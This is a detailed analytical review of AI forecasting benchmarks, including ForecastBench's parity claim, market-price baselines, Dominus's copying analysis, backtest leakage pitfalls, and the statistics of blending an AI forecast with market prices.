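Claude Opus 4.5's modest success also depends on the baseline. Nel gives the share of "yes" outcomes for nearly every category. Among categories with at least eight questions, it ranges from 12.5% for financial questions to 60% for questions about companies. Always forecasting the category's rate would have scored about 0.225, slightly better than Claude's reported 0.227. That comparison is unfair to the model because the rates come from the test itself. A person who knew the true long-run rates could expect to score about 0.235. Against that score, Claude's skill falls from 0.06 to about 0.03.

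### Newer models on cancer trials

More recent models have done much better against a base rate, but on events whose outcomes they may have remembered. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four models whether 675 large cancer trials would run to completion or stop early. The models saw each trial's design but not its title or registry number, and they had no search. The main baseline was the 84.2% completion rate of trials that had started by 2015. The completion rate among the test trials was 75.4%.

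| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill score against always 84.2% | Skill score against always 75.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.113 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.142 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.150 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.258 | −0.34 | −0.39 |

The models got these scores without seeing the number of patients in each trial, which can reveal the outcome. When a trial stops early, the registry replaces the planned number of patients with the number actually enrolled, so an unusually small number often means that the trial stopped early. Fezzi reported results with and without this number, and the models did better with it.

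Removing that number did not stop the models from recognizing trials. When Fezzi asked them to identify trials from the design alone, Claude gave the exact eight-digit registry number for 69% of the trials and GPT-5.5 for 63%. Such a number can't be guessed from a trial's design. The outcomes that Claude reported remembering were right 87% of the time.

Fezzi therefore tested the models on 136 other trials whose final status appeared in the registry from December 2025 onward, after GPT-5.5's training cutoff. The score is how often a model gave a completed trial a higher probability than a stopped one, and chance is 50%. Claude's score fell from 90% on the main test to 72%, and GPT-5.5's fell from 84% to 65%. The scores for Gemini and DeepSeek were not clearly better than chance.

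Fezzi gives no Brier scores for the newer trials, so the models' skill against the base rate is unknown. If Claude's probabilities were well calibrated and followed a bell curve within each group, ranking 72% of pairs correctly would correspond to a skill score of roughly 0.1. Li and colleagues found a similar score for older Claude models on Polymarket questions, but the two sets of questions are too different for a close comparison.

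Losing the ability to recall outcomes may not explain the whole decline. Claude's training data ended in June 2026, so it could have seen the outcomes of 93 of the 136 trials. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was one percentage point on those 93 trials and 24 points on the 43 whose outcomes neither model could have seen. If memory explained the decline, the lead should have been larger on the 93. The later trials may instead have been harder to forecast. However, only nine of the 43 had stopped, so the 24-point lead is very uncertain.

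### Simulated worlds that no model can remember

Researchers can rule out memory of the outcomes by testing models on simulated events. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused computer simulations partway through, gave 24 language models a written report on the situation, and asked what would happen next. They then continued each simulation 1,000 times with different random numbers. If an event occurred in 300 of those runs, its true chance was about 30%, and they could score a forecast by the squared difference between it and that chance.

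The baseline was the average chance of the same kind of event, over the same length of time, in the other simulated worlds. This is much more specific than the single figure used in the Polymarket and Kalshi tests. In a city simulation based on SimCity, 17 of the 24 models beat the baseline on events with a true chance between 5% and 95%, but none did in a strategy game based on Civilization. There, the best model scored 0.103 and the base rate scored 0.074, equivalent to typical misses of about 32 and 27 percentage points.

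The comparison in the strategy game was somewhat unfair to the models. Their reports covered only the first 60 turns, when few cities had changed hands and most civilizations were still small. The base rate came from seven other games that had reached turn 210, so it reflected later stages that the models had no information about. A human newcomer to the game would have had the same disadvantage. Lee and colleagues also ran most models at their lowest available reasoning setting, which may have reduced their scores.

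The models were especially poor at forecasting rare events, whose chances they overestimated. In the city simulation, these events had an average chance of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. In the strategy game, the average chance was 2%, and the average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%. More capable models overestimated less in the city simulation. For events this rare, "always no" would have been closer to the truth on average than any of the 24 models.

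## ForecastBench entrants against the market price they were shown

Language models that cannot search the web or see a market price have beaten the base rate on prediction-market questions only modestly, if at all. ForecastBench, a contest that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2024, lets its leading entrants do both. The base rate is too weak a baseline for these entrants on market questions, because they can copy the price without forecasting anything. In July 2026, the institute announced that AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. A month later, an outside analysis found that three quarters of the leaderboard's entries scored no better on market questions than they would have by copying the price.

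### Questions, rounds and the human panel

Every two weeks the institute releases 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. Market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. A program generates the dataset questions from templates and regularly updated records, such as share prices, economic statistics, counts of riots and Wikipedia tables. One dataset question asks whether a measure of expected US inflation will be higher a year later.

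The institute builds each set of questions ten days before the forecasts are due and records that day's market prices. Entrants on the main "tournament" leaderboard are shown this price with each market question. They may also search the web, combine several models or use other tools. They give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, for dates from one week to ten years ahead. Nobody knows the outcomes when the forecasts are due, which rules out leakage. A new entry appears on the leaderboard after 50 days, to allow enough questions to resolve.

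The human forecasts all date from July 2024. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how 39 superforecasters spent nine days on 200 questions. Each started with 20 questions, and about halfway through they could read one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer more. For each question, the institute scores the median forecast of about eight people. Like the AI entrants, the superforecasters saw the market prices.

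In the first results, the superforecasters' median had a Brier score of 0.096. The median of 500 members of the public scored 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet when shown the market prices, scored 0.122. Those figures included market questions that had not yet resolved, which the researchers scored against the latest crowd forecast, so entrants that stayed close to the crowd had an advantage.

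The institute also runs trivial forecasters for reference. One of them, the Imputed Forecaster, submits the market price on the day the forecasts are due. Under the original rules, an entrant that failed to answer a market question received this price as its forecast. That was generous, because the price was more accurate than almost any entrant's forecasts. An entrant that skips a question now receives a forecast of 50%.

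### The Brier Index and the difficulty adjustment

In March 2026 the institute began to publish its scores on a new scale:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that a score of 70.6 matches that of a forecaster who assigns a 70.6% probability to every event that happens and 29.4% to every event that doesn't. It does not mean 70.6% of the forecasts were right.

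On a single question, the square root rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% expects an index of 58, while one who says 100% expects 70. The institute takes the square root only after averaging hundreds of questions, which nearly removes this incentive. The square root also makes the same drop in Brier score add more points when the score is already low. Cutting the score from 0.20 to 0.18 adds 2.3 points to the index, while cutting it from 0.06 to 0.04 adds 4.5.

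Entrants from different years answered different questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. For market questions, the adjustment subtracts the error of the market price on the due date:

Adjusted score = average of (entrant's squared error − squared error of the due-date price)

The institute then adds a constant, C, and converts the result to the index. C is the average squared error of the due-date price over all resolved market questions. On August 11, 2026, C was 0.0769. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the due-date price had 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173. Their index was 100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)), or 75.6. The forum author Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recomputed these figures from the public data and code.

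Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how all the entrants did on each one. The overall score is the plain average of the market and dataset indexes, so the superforecasters' 57 market questions count as much as their 521 dataset questions.

C changes as more questions resolve, and every index changes with it. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and adjusted score stayed the same. The index fell because the newly resolved questions were harder for the market, which raised C by 37%. Index scores from different dates therefore shouldn't be compared. The adjusted score avoids this problem.

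### What base rates achieve on the dataset questions

The no-change forecast implies different probabilities for different dataset questions. If a swimmer holds a world record, it implies that the swimmer will still hold it next month. If the question is whether a share price will be higher, it implies a probability close to 50%, because the price is about as likely to rise as to fall. Suppose half the questions are of each kind and 95% of records survive. Someone who knows nothing about any swimmer or company can then expect a Brier score of 0.149 and an index of 61 by always giving 95% to the first kind and 50% to the second.

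Kevin Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tested such rules on two ForecastBench rounds from the autumn of 2025. One baseline, which used no language model, gave the market price on market questions and, on dataset questions, the base rate for that source and kind of question. The base rates scored 58.3 on 200 dataset questions, equivalent to a Brier score of 0.174, which is 30% lower than the score from always answering 50%. The table compares the baseline with three systems that led the leaderboard in April 2026. Grok and Foresight each took part in only one of the two rounds, so their baselines differ.

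| Entrant | Dataset index | Base rates, same questions | Market index | Market price, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | 59.6 | 58.3 | 82.0 | 81.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 61.4 | 56.7 | 79.5 | 81.4 |
| Foresight-32B | 57.6 | 59.9 | 81.0 | 81.6 |

Grok clearly beat the base rates on dataset questions, with a squared error about a fifth lower. Cassi's lead over the base rates was small enough to be luck, and Foresight did worse than they did. Overall, none of the three was significantly better than a combination of prices and base rates, which scored 69.9, but Kevin Murphy's own search-based system was. Developers have since improved their entries, but a dataset score in the high 50s can still be reached without forecasting skill.

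### The parity announcement

The institute had expected AI to match superforecasters later. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in model scores and projected parity in November 2026. In March 2026, when superforecasters led the best AI by 70.6 to 67.9 overall, the new projected date was May 2027.

On July 16, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Four submissions were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters: one from the forecasting company Cassi AI, two from xAI and one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system writes sub-questions and search queries, gathers recent news, and has several models make forecasts before another model produces the final probability.

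The evidence for parity was a set of p-values, each the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the measured one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's submissions and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Gaps of that size could easily be luck, but a high p-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equally accurate, because there may be too little data to tell them apart.

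There was little human data on market questions. Dominus's 95% interval for the superforecasters' adjusted score runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016, equivalent to an index of about 73 to 80. A system could be a few points better or worse than the superforecasters on these questions without the test detecting it.

The institute also reported that Cassi's system was the first model to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. It considered this important because market questions often call for judgment about one-off events, while dataset questions favor programs that can look up a lot of data. In August the lead was one index point, 76.6 to 75.6. The two adjusted scores differ by 0.0047, about 0.4 times the standard error of the difference, so the ranking is no evidence that Cassi is better.

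The institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasts in 2024 and that the statistical comparison with them grows less reliable over time. It added that the results could shift as more questions resolved, and that the overlapping confidence intervals were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. The evidence for an AI lead was stronger on dataset questions. On the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only those questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

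### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputed the announcement eight days later. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound, and the institute had already conceded the main one.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems that improve every few months are compared with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. On market questions, the only link between the two is the market price, so the comparison assumes that beating the price was as hard in 2024 as in 2026. The adjustment understates how good the newer AI systems are if prices have since become more accurate, and overstates it if they have become less accurate. The institute can't tell which has happened without new human forecasts.

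The company also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams usually do better. This is partly unfair, since Karger and colleagues describe a stage when the forecasters shared their reasoning. Still, the panel had nine days and about eight people per question. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says that even a basic job for a client typically involves at least 16 superforecasters, who can update their forecasts as news arrives. The panel's score therefore probably understates what superforecasters can do with more people and time.

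Good Judgment objects that many market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, resemble dataset questions. It adds that AI developers now know the dataset templates and sources and can prepare for them, which the superforecasters could not do in 2024.

The strongest objection is that the new leaders may have copied the market prices they were shown. The institute had reported in 2025 that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with those prices. GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. Good Judgment pointed out that the July announcement included no check of whether the new leaders were doing the same.

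As further evidence, Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market by relying heavily on market prices. The company says that superforecasters did better, giving a 100% chance of a cut in September 2025 when the market was in the low 90s. This is a weak example because, when the event happens, the squared error of a 100% forecast is only 0.006 lower than that of a 92% forecast. A single failure would cancel the gains from 24 such successes.

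The institute promised a new superforecaster round and new dataset questions for the fall of 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. In November Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at the institute, still described AI systems as approaching the best human forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, wrote the same month that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance", but for ForecastBench the article links to the July announcement. Metaculus recruits professionals for each new contest. They finished ahead of the best bots in the summer of 2026, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the margin was far from significant.

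### The score for copying the price

Dominus asked what an entrant would score on market questions if it submitted the market price unchanged. The answer follows from the scoring formula in three steps.

1. An entrant that submitted the due-date price would have an adjusted score of zero. Its index would be 100 × (1 − √0.076935) = 72.26.
2. The price that entrants saw was ten days older and less accurate. On the 3,175 resolved questions where both prices are known, the shown price had a Brier score of 0.084268 and the due-date price had 0.076674, a difference of 0.007594.
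3. An entrant that submitted the shown price would therefore score 100 × (1 − √(0.076935 + 0.007594)) = 70.93.

| Forecaster | Adjusted score (lower is better) | Market index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's May 2026 entry | −0.022 | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.017 | 75.6 |
| Due-date price | 0 | 72.3 |
| Shown price | 0.008 | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the shown price | about 0.025 | 68.1 |
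| ForecastBench's own models, without it | about 0.16 | 51.5 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored at or below the shown-price line and 239 at or below the due-date line. An entrant with a score of 69 did far better than the 50 for always answering 50%, but would have scored higher by submitting the price it was shown. These lines apply only to August 2026. In April the due-date line was 76.3, just above the best AI score on market questions at that time, 75.8.

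The due-date price is harder to beat because ten days of news have moved it closer to the outcome. Dominus argues that entrants could not have matched it by copying, since none of them were given that price. But an entrant with web search could look up the live price just before submitting, as Bastani and colleagues had noted. The institute told Dominus that it uses the due-date price for this reason. The due-date price is the fair baseline for systems with web access, while the shown price is fair for a model that sees only the question and that price.

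The gap between the shown price and the due-date price was much wider for the superforecasters' questions. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by Vaticinus Research, a group that builds forecasting systems, evidently uses the shown price. It reports a Brier score of 0.131 for the market and 0.087 for the superforecasters' median on 56 questions. With Dominus's figures for the due-date price, the market scores 0.100 and the superforecasters 0.083 on 57 questions. The superforecasters' skill score is therefore 0.34 against the shown price and 0.17 against the due-date price. About half of their apparent advantage over the shown price could have come from newer information that the market also had by the due date.

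### Testing 527 entries at once

Many entries score a little above or below the price by luck, so Dominus tested all 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. Many of these entries no longer appear on the leaderboard. For each entry, Dominus redrew the questions at random 2,000 times to see how much the adjusted score could vary by chance.

If an entry is exactly as good as the price, its 95% interval will still fall entirely on the winning side 2.5% of the time by chance. On the uncorrected test, 437 entries were significantly worse than the price, and the other 90 might have been as good as it. We would expect about 2.2 of those 90 to look significantly better by chance, and two did, Cassi's entry from May 2026 (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017).

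To correct for this, Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries, here to 5%. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that rises with its rank. With 527 tests, the threshold is 0.05 ÷ 527, or about 0.0001, for the smallest p-value, about 0.0002 for the second smallest, and so on. When a p-value meets its threshold, it passes along with every smaller one. After the correction, no entry was significantly better than the price, and 442 were significantly worse.

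Dominus evidently tested wins and losses separately. This choice changes the result for the two leaders, Cassi and the superforecasters, whose two-sided p-values are about 0.008 and 0.034. The procedure's threshold becomes more lenient as the number of discoveries grows, so in a single pool of two-sided tests, the hundreds of clear losses would have raised it to about 0.04, and both leaders would have passed. Separate tests are the better choice here, because poor results from many forecasters are not evidence that the best ones are good.

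Dominus argues that readers may accept the uncorrected p-values of Cassi and the superforecasters because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. A researcher who tests one hypothesis chosen in advance doesn't need to correct for 526 others. This argument is strong for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its human reference in 2024, before any of the questions had resolved. It is weaker for Cassi, which the institute named in July because it was already at the top of the leaderboard. Most of the results behind that ranking were presumably still in the data that Dominus tested in August. Questions that resolve later will be a better test of Cassi.

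Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown, but the tests used the adjusted score, which compares them with the due-date price, which is harder to beat. Some of the entries may therefore have matched or beaten the price they were shown. The Vaticinus paper found that seven of 23 individual superforecasters beat the price in the July 2024 round, after a similar but looser correction that allowed 10% false discoveries. So "none beat it" is a sound summary of the comparison with the due-date price, but probably too strong for the price entrants were shown.

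Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had received a favorable mix of questions, because entrants generally do better relative to the market when its price is close to 50%. Correcting for the mix changed their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

### What the price is worth to a model

The institute runs its own set of models with simple prompts, with and without showing them the market price. Dominus compared 30 such pairs of runs on identical questions. The median index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. The index was higher with the price in 29 of the 30 pairs.

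Even with the price, these models scored below the 70.9 they would have received for repeating it, so on average their changes made it worse. The same was true in the first round. On the full set of market questions, the shown price had a Brier score of 0.069, while the best of 130 combinations of model and prompt had 0.100. Fourteen of the top 15 combinations had received the price.

Like Finley's tornado forecasts, a model's forecasts can score worse than the baseline and still contain useful information. In that case, moving the price slightly toward the model's forecast would give a better score than either one alone. The Vaticinus paper tests for this by predicting outcomes from the price alone and then from the price and the forecast together.

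Over 25 rounds, from July 2024 to May 2026, adding a typical model's forecast to the market price raised the probability given to the actual outcome by only about 0.1% of its value. For an individual superforecaster in the 2024 round, the gain was about 10%. Newer models did no better than older ones. However, the models in this test were mostly the institute's own, without the tools that leading entrants use. Outside entrants with search and other tools added somewhat more, but that result depended on a single good round. The superforecaster figure also comes from one round, and on the 56 questions common to both groups, the 95% interval for the gap nearly reaches zero.

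Search seems to matter more than the choice of model. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), a backtest on 287 questions, without search every model trailed the market consensus. Search raised Brier Index scores by 3.4 points on average and brought the leading systems level with the market.

Dominus also looked for signs of copying among the top 30 entries. For one anonymous entry, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price, and for several others the share was above 40%. This doesn't prove copying, because half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where a careful forecaster would often land close to the price anyway. An entrant might also have reached the same number through its own research. The institute could test for copying by running the leading systems with and without access to prices, as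 it does with its own models.

### How accurate market prices are

The due-date price's Brier score of 0.077 is low largely because of those near-certain questions. If prices are well calibrated, a question priced within five points of 0% or 100% has an expected score of at most 0.0475. The other half must then average at least 0.106, which is still much better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

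The 2024 US election allows a comparison with a stronger baseline than a constant 50% forecast. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) scored market prices and poll-based statistical models daily over the last month of the campaign. Kalshi supplied some of the data. The table gives average daily Brier scores.

| Forecaster | National race | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
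|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| Silver Bulletin (polls) | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| The Economist (polls) | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |
| FiveThirtyEight (polls) | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |

The national result is weak evidence because there was only one outcome. The large markets gave Donald Trump an average chance of 57–60%, and the poll-based models gave 50–51%. A forecast of 58% scores 0.18 if Trump wins and 0.34 if he loses, while 50% scores 0.25 either way. If Kamala Harris had won, the same market prices would have scored worse than the models. Thirty days of scores don't change this, since they all depend on the same result. The seven battleground states add less evidence than seven independent outcomes would, because they all went to Trump and polling errors tend to be similar across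 states.

The Senate races are a better test because there were 19 of them and they did not all go the same way. Both markets scored 0.090 on these races, slightly better than FiveThirtyEight and clearly better than The Economist. So market prices were at least as good as well-known statistical models built by specialists, and anyone could read them for free.

The PredictIt exchange, which limits each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219 on the national race, between the scores of the large markets and the models. In the House districts, FiveThirtyEight easily beat Kalshi. Kalshi's House contracts opened only six days before the election and attracted $236,000 in total, compared with $10 million for the Senate races. Crane and Strumpf attribute the poor prices to the small sums at stake, though they acknowledge that six days are too few to rule out bad luck.

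ForecastBench favors actively traded questions for this reason, but its sources range from large exchanges to sites where people state probabilities without betting. Beating the price on a busy Polymarket question is therefore probably more impressive than beating the crowd by the same margin on a question few people have considered. The leaderboard combines both kinds of question into a single market score.

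## Backtested claims of beating the human crowd

ForecastBench uses questions about events that have not happened yet, so developers can wait months for a reliable score. A backtest is much faster because it uses questions that have already resolved. The developer limits the system to information from before each forecast date and compares its forecasts with those people made at the time. Since 2024, several teams have used backtests to claim that AI matches or beats human crowds. A crowd forecast is hard to beat, but it becomes much easier if the system gets even a little information from after the forecast date.

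### The claims of 2024

Danny Halawi and colleagues built a system that searches for news before it forecasts. They reported that it came close to the crowd on competitive forecasting sites and surpassed it in some settings. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* points out that the system clearly lost to the crowd in the main result. Its Brier score was 0.179 and the crowd's was 0.149, a skill score of −0.20 against the crowd. Halawi and colleagues had described differences above 0.02 as large. FutureSearch builds AI forecasters and declares a conflict of interest, but these figures come from Halawi and colleagues' paper, which FutureSearch considers by far the best of the four it reviewed.

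Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 questions and concluded that it rivaled a human crowd. According to FutureSearch, nine of the 12 models had no internet access. The researchers treated two forecasters as equally good if their Brier scores were within 0.081 of each other. The human crowd scored 0.19, so a score as high as 0.271 counted as a tie. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 and would also have tied, so the result is weak evidence that the models were as good as people.

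In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (2024), Phan, Zeng and colleagues made the boldest claim, calling their bot FiveThirtyNine superhuman because it did about as well as crowds, which usually beat individual people. The bot used OpenAI's GPT-4o to search for articles, weigh the arguments and state a probability. On 177 resolved Metaculus questions, its accuracy was 87.7% and the crowd's was 87.0%, a difference of about one question.

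The Brier scores were just as close. The bot's raw forecasts scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd's 0.0952. The bot beat the crowd, with a score of 0.0934, only after Phan and colleagues recalibrated its probabilities but not the crowd's. That lead of 0.0018 could easily be due to chance. Even if the paired differences between bot and crowd had a standard deviation of only 0.05, the standard error over 177 questions would be 0.0038, about twice the lead.

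Halawi then ran the bot's code on 324 newer questions. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, as quoted in the online discussion *AI forecasting bots incoming*. That put the bot about halfway between the crowd and a constant forecast of 50%. The rerun was informal, and one participant wanted someone else to check it before trusting it. But the crowd's lead in the rerun was 30 times the lead that Phan and colleagues had reported for the bot.

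### How answers leak into a backtest

A system can do well in a backtest without forecasting well. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains several ways this happens.

Researchers can give away answers by choosing only questions that have resolved. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the question had resolved by 2025 can deduce that the answer is "no". Similarly, a question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can have resolved by January 2024 only if the answer is "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had resolved early in this way.

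The crowd had no such clue when it made its forecasts. If its Brier score on those 3.8% of questions was 0.15 and a system scored a perfect 0 on them, the system would gain 0.0057 on the crowd across the whole test, three times FiveThirtyNine's lead. A general tendency to answer "yes" to questions with distant deadlines would also help, even if the system didn't detect that it was being tested.

Questions that researchers write afterward from news reports can be worse. One asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Simple classifiers reached over 80% accuracy on one such dataset by exploiting shortcuts in its questions. For these tests, a program given only the question's wording would be a better baseline than always forecasting 50%.

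Search engines are another source of leaks, because they often misdate pages. A participant in *AI forecasting bots incoming* searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with a cutoff of October 1, 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but included updates from April 2024. One of FiveThirtyNine's test questions was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. Even correctly dated pages can give hints, because today's search engine ranks the old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" in pages from before 2020, they got results about US politics, although the date had little political meaning until the 2021 attack on the Capitol.

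A system has an advantage if it sees information newer than the crowd's forecast. On ForecastBench, ten days of news lowered the market price's Brier score by 0.0076, about four times FiveThirtyNine's lead over the crowd. A system could therefore appear to beat the crowd only because it read pages from the following week.

A model may also have learned about events after its stated training cutoff, which would let it recall answers that the crowd had to predict. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, and it normally denied knowing of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of the meeting, November 15. This is not conclusive, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible November meeting. In a clearer example from Halawi, GPT-4o knew that Mike Johnson had become speaker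 of the US House of Representatives in late October, and the Metaculus dataset included a question on that.

A model can match the crowd without any forecasting skill by copying human forecasts, and it will then easily beat weaker baselines such as the base rate. For example, people had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and their odds and arguments were public. Paleka and colleagues would therefore give the system the crowd forecast openly and measure how much the system improves on it.

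A forecaster can also do well in a backtest by gambling. Suppose 100 questions depend on which party wins one election, and each party has an even chance. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. One who answers as if one party is certain to win is equally likely to get a perfect 0 or the worst score, 1, so the expected score is 0.5. If ten developers gamble this way and split evenly between the parties, five of them will top the ranking. Testing the same system over several separate periods makes such luck much less likely to last.

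Paleka and colleagues have no proof that these problems inflated any particular published result. But several of the leaks are large compared with the narrow leads researchers have reported, so a small gain in a backtest is weak evidence until the backtest has been audited.

### The AIA Forecaster against superforecasters

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) carried out such an audit in *AIA Forecaster*. Their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, has ten AI agents research each question separately. A supervising agent looks for disagreements among the ten and runs more searches to settle them. The last step makes the forecast more extreme by raising its odds to the power of √3 (about 1.73), which turns 70% into 81%.

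They tested the system on questions that superforecasters had answered for ForecastBench in July 2024, and on 322 heavily traded prediction markets that closed in April and May 2025. The system made forecasts for each market on five dates, 1,610 in all. The table gives the Brier scores.

| Questions | AIA Forecaster | Superforecasters | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, 498 questions | 0.108 | 0.111 | – |
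| ForecastBench, later data, 602 questions | 0.110 | 0.115 | – |
| ForecastBench, 76 market questions | 0.075 | 0.074 | 0.097 |
| Heavily traded markets, 1,610 forecasts | 0.126 | – | 0.111 |

None of the differences from superforecasters was significant (p = 0.15, 0.09 and 0.43). As with ForecastBench's own announcement of parity, this does not show that the AI and the superforecasters are equally good. The three comparisons also overlap, because the 76 market questions are among the 498 and the set of 602 is a later version of the same benchmark.

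The system's lead in the first row depends on the last step, the correction. Before it, the system scored 0.1125, slightly worse than the superforecasters' 0.1110. But unlike Phan and colleagues, Alur and colleagues also applied the correction to the superforecasters' forecasts. The system stayed ahead even at the correction strength that worked best for the superforecasters.

The version that scored 0.075 on the 76 market questions had access to the market price, as the superforecasters did. Without the price, the system scored 0.085, still better than the price's 0.097. A version that had the price but could not search scored 0.103, worse than the price alone.

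The test was still open to leaks. Every question had resolved by June 2025, but a few had deadlines as late as 2050, and a question like that usually resolves early only because the event has happened. The search tools also returned information from after the cutoff. A search about a company's shares with a cutoff of July 21, 2024 returned the price from July 2025, taken from a live display on a web page.

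Alur and colleagues had a language model look for such leaks, checked 502 of its verdicts by hand, and estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained information from the future. Removing every flagged response raised the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question that had at least five flags raised it to 0.1166. The leaks therefore explain little of the result, unless the checker missed many of them.

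The same audit found a much more serious case. With one of OpenAI's openly available models in place of the usual one, the system scored 0.108 on the heavily traded markets and seemed to beat the market price, which scored 0.111. But 17% of that model's news searches had returned information about the outcome, and these searches affected 57% of the questions. Alur and colleagues called the result "a mirage" and discarded it, although it would have looked like their best result without the audit.

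The system's usual version had 14% more error than the price on these markets. The p-value was 0.057, and because the 1,610 forecasts concern only 322 outcomes, they are somewhat weaker evidence than the same number of forecasts on separate outcomes would be. Still, a busy market was evidently harder to beat than the mix of sites that supplies ForecastBench.

Alur and colleagues also made live forecasts in August 2025, which removes the risk of leaks. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 without seeing the market price, and the price scored 0.111, but 64 markets are too few to tell which was better. Without search, the system scored 0.361, far worse than the 0.25 that always forecasting 50% would score.

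### Why a weaker forecaster can improve the price

The AIA Forecaster was less accurate than the market price on heavily traded markets, but a blend of the two was more accurate than either. The best blend, with weights of 0.67 on the price and 0.33 on the AI, had a Brier score of 0.106, compared with 0.111 for the price alone.

Blending an AI's forecast with the market price can beat the price alone, even when the AI is less accurate, because the two make different mistakes. Suppose an event has a true chance of 72%, the price is 80% and the AI's forecast is 60%. The AI's forecast is further from the true chance, so its expected Brier score is worse, at 0.216 against 0.208 for the price. A blend with two-thirds of the weight on the price gives 73.3%, which is closer than either and has an expected score of 0.202. If the true chance were 85%, both forecasts would be too low and the blend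 would be worse than the price. Whether blending helps overall depends on how often the errors offset each other.

There is an exact formula for this. If the AI's forecast has weight w and the price has weight 1 − w, then:

Blend's Brier score = (1 − w) × price's score + w × AI's score − w(1 − w) × D

D is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. The first two terms are a weighted average of the separate scores, and the last is a bonus for disagreement. When w is small, the bonus is about w × D, while the cost of using a worse forecaster is w times the gap between the two scores. A small amount of the AI's forecast therefore improves the price whenever D is larger than that gap. The best weight for the AI is:

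w = ½ × (1 − gap ÷ D)

With this weight, the blend improves on the price by w²D. On the heavily traded markets, the gap was 0.1258 − 0.1106 = 0.0152, so a best weight of 0.33 implies that D was about 0.045, or a typical disagreement of 21 percentage points. The formula gives the blend a score of 0.1057, which agrees with the reported 0.106. In the live test, the average squared difference between the AI's forecasts and the prices of markets still open was similar, at 0.052.

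The best weight on the AI's forecasts is positive only if its disagreements with the price contain information that the price lacks, or if the price is badly calibrated. For example, a person who always says 50% often disagrees strongly with the price. But if the price is well calibrated, that person's score is worse than the price's by exactly D, so the best weight on their forecasts is zero.

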